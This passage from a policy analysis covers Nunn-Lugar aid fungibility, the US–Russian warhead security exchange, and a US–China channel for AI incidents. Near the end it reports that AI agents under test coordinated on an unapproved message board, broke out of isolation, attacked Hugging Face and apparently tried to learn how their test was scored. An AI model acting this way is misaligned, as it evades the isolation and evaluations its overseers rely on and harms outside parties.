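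| Russia's spending without aid | Most the aid can free | Least the aid adds to security |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 |

A donor can improve the split by requiring the recipient to keep spending its own money. If Russia must keep spending 20 of its original 30, the aid frees at most 10 and adds at least 30. The first of the six conditions, on investing substantially in destruction, was a loose version of this rule. But the donor can't enforce the rule strictly without knowing *b*, and the recipient has a strong incentive to say that *b* is close to zero. For example, Russian officials said that a lack of storage space would slow the dismantling of warheads, but American agencies could not confirm a shortage.

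Not all freed money goes to weapons, either. If Russia spent a fifth of the freed 30 on new arms, its military would gain 6, and Washington would have to weigh that against the 10 added to security. The aid could easily be worthwhile, because a stolen warhead is a greater danger to the United States than a slightly larger Russian army.

Defenders of the programme often replied that nobody could divert the aid to the army because it came as equipment and contracts. This answers the concern about theft, but only partly answers the one about fungibility. If Russia was already going to buy a crane, a donated one freed that money for other uses. Auditors can check that the crane is at the right base, but not how Russia used the money it saved. Even the checks on equipment started late. The Pentagon completed its first audit in Russia, of the railcar kits, in May 1995, and GAO found that the Pentagon's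 report to Congress that year contained outdated and inaccurate lists of what it had delivered.

Aid in kind is less likely to free money for weapons when the recipient would never have bought the goods or services itself. It also tends to free less money than the donor spends. If an American contractor does a job at American prices, Russia saves only what its own crew would have cost, which might be a fraction of the contractor's price.

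### What Russia would have done without the aid

The critics' case is strongest on missiles and launchers. The Pentagon had told Congress that Russia could not meet its obligations under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, without American help. In 1994, GAO's auditors called this overstated. The Soviet Union and Russia had been dismantling launchers under arms control treaties for decades, and Russia already owned equipment like that on the American list. Russia reached the treaty's limit on launchers by April 1995, years ahead of schedule. Officials then argued instead that the aid would speed up the work and help with the deeper cuts of START II.

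Even here, some of the aid probably added something. Draining and destroying thousands of tons of liquid rocket fuel was a serious bottleneck, and Russian officials said it had forced them to stop dismantling missiles in Kazakhstan for three months. Russia also had little experience disposing of large quantities of solid fuel.

Russia turned down American help with dismantling the warheads themselves, so no aid for that work could have freed Russian money for weapons. Russia was already taking apart 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year.

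Without the aid, Russia would probably have spent much less than the program did on guarding its weapons and materials. Nuclear sites kept their records on paper and lacked modern monitors to detect someone carrying material out. A shortage of Russian funds delayed the installation of the donated railcar kits, so Russia was unlikely to have bought the kits itself.

American officials also expected Russia to give a low priority to destroying its 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, which would cost an estimated $5–10 billion. But aid could achieve little even where Russia seemed unlikely to spend its own money. By mid-1995, after three years of talks and studies, the programme had not helped destroy any of these weapons.

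In Ukraine and Kazakhstan, the aid freed very little money because neither country could have done the work alone. The critics' argument was also less relevant there, since neither was going to build new nuclear weapons.

### Scientists who kept their weapons jobs

Critics also complained that the grants to scientists helped support the Russian weapons programme. Nunn-Lugar officials often described the people they paid as "former" weapons scientists, but GAO found in 1995 that many were still employed at weapons institutes and that some spent as little as 10 percent of their time on the Moscow centre's projects. The centre paid them directly and banned the use of its money for weapons work, but it could not monitor the rest of their time, which they could spend on weapons.

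Officials at the centre doubted that most of these scientists had other work. They thought the scientists kept their posts for the social benefits. Even so, a grant could help a weapons institute keep a physicist it could no longer afford. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) said the aid had probably undone whatever good it did "by supporting these institutes". Another expert in the same article replied that Russia's military institutes posed little threat to the United States compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea.

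The two men disagreed about the purpose of the grants. Washington wanted to stop the scientists from selling their skills abroad, and it could accept some part-time weapons work in Russia if that kept them out of Iran. There is some evidence on whether the grants served that aim. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that about one in five Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a Wilson Center summary of a talk by Ball, reported that 12 percent of scientists who had received a Western grant would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25 percent of those who had not.

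*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) describes a survey in which a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. Gerber and Ball deliberately included many people who had applied to the Moscow centre, successfully or not, and weighted the answers to correct for this. The interviewers picked the other participants at random from staff lists. They paid each person $10, and only 52 of the scientists they contacted refused.

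The survey has two important weaknesses. First, the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who win Western grants may already be more successful or have more friends in the West, and so have less reason to consider working in Iran. Scientists who had won only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western grants, so simply winning a grant does not explain the gap. But Western grants may still have gone to a different kind of scientist.

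The second is that the interviewers could not reach the people who worried Washington most. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, refused to let them in. All 20 institutes surveyed were "open" ones, which did civilian as well as military research. The survey also missed scientists who had already left, and the interviewers had to replace 130 on their lists who were working abroad or far away. In 2004 the researchers got into eleven closed biological institutes, but only by having employees interview their own colleagues, who were unlikely to feel free to talk about moving to North Korea.

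The State Department helped fund the Moscow centre and also paid for the survey, but Gerber and Ball say department officials never pressed them for a particular result.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) has stronger evidence on the effects of grants, though from a private programme. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed three publications since 1988. Ganguli compared those who just met this requirement with those who just missed it, since the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. The grant more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cutoff published, and it kept more of them in science. It seems to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A second grant of $1,000 for research teams may have made it easier to leave, perhaps because it kept scientists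 productive enough to find jobs abroad.

These scientists did basic research rather than bomb design. But such a small sum could change their careers only because the state had almost stopped paying them. Russian funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to Ball, so there was little state money for a foreign grant to replace.

Neither study measured whether the grants left Russian institutes with more money for weapons. GAO told Congress in 2000 that the United States might never know how much the aid reduced the scientists' desire to sell their skills.

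### Did the Russian military gain?

The Cato Institute argued in 1996 that Nunn-Lugar had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed resources for modernization and the war in Chechnya. It also argued that the programme had so far done very little. The two claims can hardly both be true on a large scale, because aid that had not yet arrived or been put to use could not have saved Russia much money.

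The timing does not fit well with the claim that the aid freed money for the war in Chechnya, either. Russia invaded in December 1994, three months after the first dismantling equipment arrived. As of March 1995, the Pentagon's contractors had done $56 million of dismantling work for Russia, some of it on equipment they had not yet delivered.

The aid probably freed money equal to at most about 1 percent of Russia's annual military spending. By May 1995 the Pentagon had paid out $177 million for all four countries. GAO checked 18 projects and found that the work done was worth nearly twice the recorded payments, so the true total may have been around $350 million over three years. Russia was then spending about $12 billion a year on its military at market exchange rates, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The 1 percent estimate assumes that all the aid went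 to Russia and that every dollar freed another for the military.

The limit was higher by the end of the decade. The rouble collapsed in 1998, and in 1999 Russian military spending was worth less than $7 billion, while the American programmes had grown to several hundred million dollars a year. The aid could then have freed 5 percent or more of the military budget, but only if Russia would otherwise have paid for everything itself. Russia was least likely to have done so in these years, when it was at its poorest. The International Reporting Project's *Nuclear Legacy* reports that Russia's economic output fell 45 percent between 1991 and 1999.

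The Russian military shrank during most of the period when critics were warning that aid would strengthen it. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organization, describes a "chaotic reduction" from 2.7 million to 1.8 million personnel between 1992 and 1997. By the Stockholm institute's estimates, military spending fell by more than half in real terms between 1992 and 1998. The new Topol-M missile entered service at the end of 1997, but Russia deployed only about ten a year at first, far fewer than the number of old missiles it was scrapping. This decline rules out the idea that American money paid for a Russian build-up in the 1990s. The aid may still have freed some Russian money, since the forces might have shrunk even faster without it.

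Russian military spending recovered after 2000, and by 2012 it was more than three times its 1998 level. Oil revenue and economic growth explain most of this increase. The recovery also strengthened the critics' argument, because a richer Russia could have paid for more of its own nuclear security, so the same amount of aid could free more Russian money for weapons. But by then the United States had another reason to keep paying, because it was not sure Russia would maintain the sensors and fences if American funding stopped. GAO had raised this worry in 2000, and after 2014 American specialists could no longer visit most of the sites to check.

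## The US–Russian warhead security exchange, 1994–2007

American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on warhead security under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement signed in 1994. Most Nunn-Lugar aid, by contrast, was equipment that a contractor could deliver and leave behind. In the exchange's most ambitious project, American engineers helped Russian engineers develop a system for monitoring stored warheads. No other case came so close to one rival helping another build a complex method of control. Several of the people involved had first worked together in 1988, before the Soviet Union collapsed.

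### The Joint Verification Experiment

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1987 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it. Three American presidents had argued that instruments outside the Soviet Union could not show for certain whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to let each side measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site so they could compare their methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

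Washington insisted on a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Electrical pulses sent down the cable bounce back from the crushed end, showing how much cable is left at each moment. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a larger explosion.

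The same cable could also pick up an electromagnetic signal from the bomb, which might reveal something about its design. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the weapons institute at Snezhinsk, recalls this problem in Hecker (2023), *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, a collection of participants' memories. The Soviet scientists struggled to explain their worry without giving away what they wanted to protect. Eventually the two sides agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which CORRTEX did not need.

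Soviet scientists attended the American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov led the Soviet technical team in Nevada. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research group in California, quotes him as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists.

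### From the test sites to an agreement

Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992 and signed the 1994 agreement. Paul White of Los Alamos had met Soviet specialists while the two sides were negotiating the experiment, and he later helped organize the first joint workshops on warhead safety. Avrorin led the Russian group at a planning meeting for the workshops in July 1993.

Newcomers also played important roles. Before 1992, Rady Ilkaev of the weapons institute at Sarov had met Americans only at talks in the Foreign Ministry, but he became one of the main Russian contacts. David Nokes, who ran Sandia's side of the work, said he got involved by accident.

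In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a private discussion about dismantling warheads. They said the work was going to plan but some problems might slow it down. White reported this to Washington and heard nothing back. While they waited, the laboratories held workshops on less sensitive subjects, such as containers that could survive an accident. Sandia set aside $1 million from its weapons budget, and by the end of September 1993 the laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues. Rodion Voznyuk, from Snezhinsk, thought the workshops were important because they let Russian security officials see that scientists could talk without breaking any rules.

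Formal negotiations then took only three short rounds. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) covers the safety of warheads during dismantlement, their protection "through external means", and advice on what either country could safely publish about warhead design. The two sides could exchange only unclassified information. A joint committee of officials from both countries' defence and atomic energy departments had to approve the programme by consensus. These limits largely excluded permissive action links (PALs), because a PAL sits inside the warhead and its design is secret.

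Even unclassified information could be very useful. Technicians who take old warheads apart sometimes find the explosive stuck to other components. At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, specialists from Lawrence Livermore described how they dissolved the explosive with the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russians announced that the United States had "given us a gift".

### What TOBOS monitored

TOBOS is the Russian acronym for "technologies for ensuring the safety of hazardous systems". The project grew out of the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), which Russian weapons institutes and companies designed to monitor the condition of a warhead in its container.

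The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that Russia would not accept American monitoring equipment inside its storage sites. Such equipment has to send out regular reports, and Russian officers would have wanted to be certain that these went only to them. The Americans therefore helped the Russians build their own system.

They tried it out in a mock storage site in southern Moscow, which opened in December 1999. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes a typical run. A truck brings in a container, and a crane unloads it. In the next room, staff check what is inside, attach a monitoring device and enter the container in the inventory. They then wheel it into a vault and dock it at an assigned place. The device then regularly reports whether the container is still there and secure to a control room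 on the site and a laboratory 15 kilometres away. If somebody opened or moved the container without permission, the guards could find out before the next inspection.

Sandia was developing a similar system, the T-1. It sent one to its Moscow counterpart, the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics (VNIIA), and received an AMIS in return, so each side could test the other's system. According to Ding, they exchanged no software code or performance data. Each side must have learned something about how the other's system performed in a laboratory, so the restriction probably protected the code and the performance data from real sites. The engineers could still discuss what a system should detect, plan tests together, and check that the equipment did not interfere with the storage staff's work.

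TOBOS moved AMIS from the laboratory to a Russian military research centre near St Petersburg, with versions for storage buildings, road vehicles and trains. The 12th Main Directorate, which held Russia's warheads, took part. Andrey Sviridov, one of the VNIIA engineers, says the Russian military later introduced some of the technology at its own facilities, but he does not say how widely.

### Ding's theory

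Ding argues that the United States shared some safety and security technologies with its rivals and withheld others depending on how complex the technology was. A state can share a simple device by describing the idea, as American officials did with early PALs, and the other side's engineers can work out the rest. Sharing a complex system also requires passing on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down.

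In 1995, an American asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy minister of atomic energy, what worried him most about maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. "People," he said. Warheads change in small ways as they age, and he feared that engineers who had never designed and tested one would not recognize which changes mattered, even with drawings and manuals.

To pass on knowledge of this kind, engineers have to spend time together, close to things both governments keep secret. Each government must trust the other's people not to use the meetings for spying, and Ding thinks this trust comes from earlier technical contact. So he expects a state to be able to share simple technologies with almost anyone, but complex ones only with a rival whose scientists its own already know. His comparison of cases looks like this:

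| | Little earlier contact | Extensive earlier contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Simpler technology** | Early PALs, Soviet Union, 1960s: shared | Nunn-Lugar equipment, Russia, 1990s: shared |
| **More complex technology** | PALs, China and Pakistan: withheld | Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, Russia: shared |

The participants' memories support his view on trust. White credits the scientists' existing relationships for the speed of the negotiations, and the filter on the cable shows how they had learned to work near secret information without exposing it. But trust is different from tacit knowledge. The Americans needed to trust the Russians before they would share the advice on dissolving explosives. Once they did, a specialist could pass it on in a single talk, and the Russians could use it without having worked beside the Americans for years.

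### Other explanations

The Soviet collapse could explain both Russian successes in the table without Ding's theory. In the 1990s Russia was poor, and Washington feared its weakness more than its strength. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admitted that his institute's first motives were curiosity and money. Voznyuk denied that economics was the main driver, but scientists may well prefer to remember the friendships. Gorbachev's thaw also made the 1988 experiment possible, and good relations in the 1990s made the exchange possible, so earlier contact might be a sign of better politics rather than the reason for sharing.

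Contact between the scientists seems to have had some effect of its own, because the laboratories went ahead in 1993 while Washington was still silent. Probably the Soviet collapse made cooperation on warheads politically possible, and the scientists' relationships determined how quickly it started and how sensitive it could become.

American law is a weaker explanation, since officials had used negative guidance to get around it for France. But the law did make it easier to refuse China and Pakistan, because the technology considered for them was classified, while the exchange with Russia covered only unclassified information.

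How ready the recipient keeps its weapons may matter more. Washington feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. This danger hardly arose with Russia, because it already had missiles ready to launch and the exchange dealt with warheads in storage or on their way to dismantlement. American officials took the danger seriously where it did arise. A Pentagon team gave Russia a computer system for tracking stored warheads. Before the team could install it at missile bases, the Pentagon demanded extensive analysis to show that it would not help Russia manage its deployed warheads, according to a team member's account published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

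With so few cases, the result also depends heavily on how Ding classifies each one. The table lists China as having little contact with the United States, which fits poorly with the long record of visits between Chinese and American nuclear scientists. China was also willing to accept an older type of PAL, closer to the ones American officials had described to the Soviet Union. If China's request belongs in the row for simpler technology, the American refusal contradicts the theory. Ding could reply that Moscow received only a general description, while China wanted help with real locks, which requires much closer cooperation. That seems fair, but the table then compares different kinds of help as well as different technologies.

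The Nunn-Lugar cell is also doubtful because the warhead-tracking system, unlike the armoured blankets and fences, was not simple. Russia's 12th Main Directorate had kept its records on paper "passports" that travelled with each warhead, and it estimated that a full count would take two to three weeks. The new system linked 42 sites, cost about $115 million and could do the count in a couple of hours. It ran on American-supplied computers and software from the American company Oracle.

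The Russians feared hidden features in the software and computers that would let the West track their warheads. Oracle therefore let Russian experts read its code in a secure room in California, where they could not bring even a pen. Russian specialists also X-rayed the computers, and the Americans paid for shielding in the walls to block electronic eavesdropping, including by the United States. Russia supplied its own encryption. The Americans were not allowed into the command centre in Moscow once it was finished.

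This system fits Ding's prediction if it is reclassified as complex technology, because the two sides had discussed it for five years before installation began in 2000. But the Russians also relied on inspection, and accepted foreign equipment at their storage sites once they had examined it themselves, which suggests that trust does not have to come from long acquaintance. TOBOS was probably harder to accept because its devices went on the warhead containers, whereas staff typed records into the tracking system by hand in a separate building.

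### The same contacts can leak secrets

Ding argues that his theory presents governments with a dilemma. If complex safety methods spread through engineers who know and trust each other, sensitive methods can spread the same way, and a government that allows this contact cannot be sure what its engineers will reveal by accident. Forbidding the contact protects secrets but may leave the government unable to help when a rival's weapons become dangerous. Even the suspicion of a leak can do great political damage, as when accusations of Chinese spying ended the American laboratories' work with China.

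The two governments tried to manage this risk with rules. A protocol signed in Moscow in 1996 extended cooperation to basic science, but only on unclassified topics without direct applications to warheads, according to a history by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). The Russians had expected the United States to provide fast computers, which can simulate nuclear explosions as well as model accidents, but the State and Commerce departments refused to allow it.

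The rules could not separate safety from weapons science entirely. Ryabev said the joint work on computing and physics gave neither side anything it could apply directly to a warhead, but had a positive effect on the Russian scientists who maintained the weapons. The United States could accept that because it also wanted those scientists to keep old warheads safe. Such an effect would be harder to accept with a rival that was still trying to catch up. RAND sees the same problem with AI and suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer.

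### How the exchange ended

The two governments renewed the agreement in 2000 and widened it with what White called a deliberately ambiguous statement on dismantlement. The laboratories began developing ways to prove to each other that a warhead had been taken apart. This work served arms control more than safety, and neither government ever used the methods. Funding grew and more institutes joined. Several of the Sandia engineers later thought the programme had lost its focus, and Olga Vorontsova, from Sarov, said it was moving closer to secret information.

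In 2003 officials told the Russian scientists not to sign new contracts, and in June 2005 the agreement expired. Many Americans blamed Russia's tighter security, while some Russians blamed new American demands about who would be liable for accidents, and both probably contributed. Existing projects continued after the agreement expired, which may be why Ding dates the end of the case to 2007. In July 2007 Sandia National Laboratories and the Snezhinsk institute presented a detector they had built together for nuclear material and explosives. Sandia finished winding up its part by 2009.

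In September 2013 the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear research. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that it covered reactor design, medicine, waste and nuclear security. The agreement had little time to work before Russia seized Crimea, and Moscow suspended it in 2016. Neither government marked the thirtieth anniversary of the 1988 experiment, but veterans at Snezhinsk wrote to Hecker to congratulate their American colleagues. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints parts of the letters.

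The laboratories appear to have no official exchange on warhead security in 2026. The remaining contact is mostly personal, among people who are retired or close to it. In *Nuclear Weapons*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Nokes and White warn that younger specialists are not getting to know each other. If Ding is right, the two countries would now find it much harder than in 1994 to share a complex safety method, even if both governments wanted to.

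## The US–China channel for AI incidents, 2023–2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Each government has published only about a sentence on it. That is much less detail than was published for the 1963 hotline, which had an annex specifying the cable route, the languages, the machines and who paid for what. Some commentators have compared the AI channel to that hotline, the Cold War "red telephone".

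### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in November 2023, and the first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China-US Focus, a policy website, the meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the American technical experts wanted to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese foreign-policy experts wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced AI chips.

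That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with leading to this statement. The talks may have helped, but the statement was also easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

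Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. They became possible again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold talks. In its statement, as given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry talked about promoting AI and improving its governance but did not mention nonstate actors.

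### The September agreement

An unofficial channel helped prepare the next step. Reuters reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a US–China dialogue of private experts, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. China's internet regulator had just warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks". At about the same time, a blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on the most advanced AI apply equally to American and Chinese models.

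On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York. He told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. She also reported that the United States had kept chip export controls, China's main concern in Geneva, out of the proposal.

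Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. After it ended, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quote the American text. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

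| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be harmless, but it could also lead to a dispute over what the channel is for. A wave of fake videos or a faulty targeting program is plainly an "AI-related" incident, but an American official might say that neither involves superintelligence.

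Both texts refer to the "next" meeting, which implies an earlier one. China's commerce ministry had said on 24 September that Bessent and He held a first dialogue on AI in New York, as part of the trade negotiations they lead. CCTV News' report on the ministry's press conference, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, does not mention Geneva.

### Did the November talks take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

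The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that "minimum guardrails" would be good, but that he and Xi had not defined them. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements.

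The Chinese account confirms neither of them. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This single sentence reports Xi's view, not a joint decision, and does not mention the armed forces. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was firmer because both leaders endorsed it.

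No report of a separate session of the dialogue had appeared by late November. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the talks should cover next, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have treated the conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, or they may have delayed the session. Neither government has announced that the channel is working or published any rules for it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

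The trade dispute did not stop the talks, but it may have reduced goodwill between the two sides. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and that attackers were already using these models.

### What the two governments have not defined

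EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, so they are the obvious people to begin with. But a finance minister and a vice premier responsible for trade cannot monitor incident reports around the clock, and a channel that is part of the trade talks may stop operating if those talks stop. In 2022, China cancelled its naval safety talks with the United States over an unrelated dispute.

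There may also be two channels, because the American and Chinese militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is unclear which one an officer should use if an AI-controlled drone strayed into the other side's airspace.

Nor is it clear what counts as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gives the fullest public list of open questions. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides had left the specifics for November. They still had to decide:

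- what makes a risk "major", and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly;
- what information it must share;
- what happens if it fails to report.

The last question suggests that somebody in Beijing wants more than a telephone line, or at least wants to appear to. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had no penalty for failing to report one. Yuyuan Tantian also argues that without reports nobody can build up the record of cases needed to see how the risks are changing. That is a good reason to report small incidents as well as grave ones, though a government would then be giving its rival a list of its own companies' failures.

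Chinese officials have said less about what they want from the talks. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, leaving the United States to propose most of it.

### Judging the channel as a confidence-building measure

Erica Lonergan argues that the channel should be judged as a voluntary confidence-building measure, not as arms control. It may lower the risk that an accident escalates, but it does not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and nobody will verify or enforce it.

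This seems right, and it answers the complaint that the agreement does not restrain anyone, but the vagueness is still a problem. The confidence-building measures that worked best in the Cold War were very specific about small things, such as the signal a captain should send when his steering failed. The AI channel has hardly begun to specify details of that kind.

Lonergan also notes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to Communist Party rule. A Chinese lab that lost control of a model would endanger its neighbours and also embarrass the Party, so officials may be slow to tell Washington. Soviet officials were similarly reluctant to disclose submarine and reactor accidents.

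Regular contact might help with this. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian nonprofit, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before such a crisis happens. The yearly meetings under the 1972 naval agreement built this kind of habit and gave officers practice at complaining to each other. The institute also promotes a nuclear-style safeguard called CATALINK, a global communications system meant to keep working when a conflict threatens to start or spread.

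Abiri objects instead that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices has a similar aim. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so Washington may find it easier to agree on warnings than on tests. Yuyuan Tantian quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could act first while the federal government catches up.

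### What a warning about Hugging Face would have said

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

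Even if the channel had existed that month, Washington might not have used it. The attacker and the victim were both American companies, so the US government could have treated the matter as a domestic crime. Beijing would still have had an interest, because Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether anyone had tampered with them. Bessent's phrase about incidents that could affect national security leaves unclear whether the channel would cover a case like this.

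If Washington had decided to send a warning, the first message could have been short: "An American company has lost control of AI agents during a test. They have broken into at least one outside company. The US government did not order this, and the company is shutting the agents down." Chinese officials would then have known what to look for and, if they believed it, that they were not seeing the start of an American cyberattack.

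The timing is harder. During the Cold War, the American air force would have known at once if it had launched a missile by mistake. Here OpenAI would have had to notice the break-in, work out that its own agents were responsible and tell the government before the government could tell Beijing. A warning on the first day would have had to leave out the number of agents and their motive, or risk getting both wrong. A warning based on METR's findings would have been accurate but weeks late. The two governments could deal with this as Washington and Moscow did in 1976, by sending a fixed opening message that commits the sender to very little, then a fuller one later.

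OpenAI might also have wanted to wait for legal advice. In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). An early admission to a foreign government could become evidence in such a case.

It is unclear who would have received a warning about an AI incident. Neither side had a staffed office, so Bessent would presumably have telephoned He Lifeng, who would then have had to find someone in Beijing who understood the problem.

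The warning would also have revealed to Beijing that an American company had agents able to organize themselves by the hundred and break into a well-known technology firm, and that the company could not contain them. The fuller message would have been more sensitive, because Chinese engineers would need to know what traces the agents left in order to check their own networks, and those traces might show which weaknesses the agents had used. If nobody had repaired those weaknesses yet, Chinese hackers would have learned from the message where to look.

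Still, METR had published much of the story by the end of August, so an early warning would have revealed most of it only a few weeks sooner. That is a modest drawback if the agents might have reached Chinese systems next. The drawback would be greater for China, where a lab's failure is more likely to stay secret if officials say nothing. A Chinese report would also support Bessent's claim that Chinese models are dangerous and the American case for restricting chips.

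Another difficulty is deciding who is responsible for an incident. In the nuclear agreements, each government answered for weapons that it owned. Bessent said on American television that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that the labs could slow down whenever they liked, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. That position may be fair to American taxpayers, but if AI agents disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital would probably not care whether the agents belonged to the Pentagon or to a company in San Francisco, and the Chinese government might not believe there was a difference.

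### Why attribution is harder than for a missile

A missile launch is very hard to hide. Satellites detect the engine's heat, radars track the flight, and the path leads back to a launch site that belongs to one of a few states. Within minutes the other side knows whose missile it is, and the main question left is whether anyone ordered the launch.

After a break-in by AI agents, the victim may not know any of this. The attack arrives through rented or hijacked computers, often in third countries, so its apparent origin is little help in finding the attacker. Identifying the model does not identify the attacker either, because anyone can run openly published models, and criminals can rent or steal access to others. Even if investigators trace the agents to a company, they still have to find out whether somebody told the agents to attack. Agents that plan, share information and cover several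 targets at once look much like a team of government hackers.

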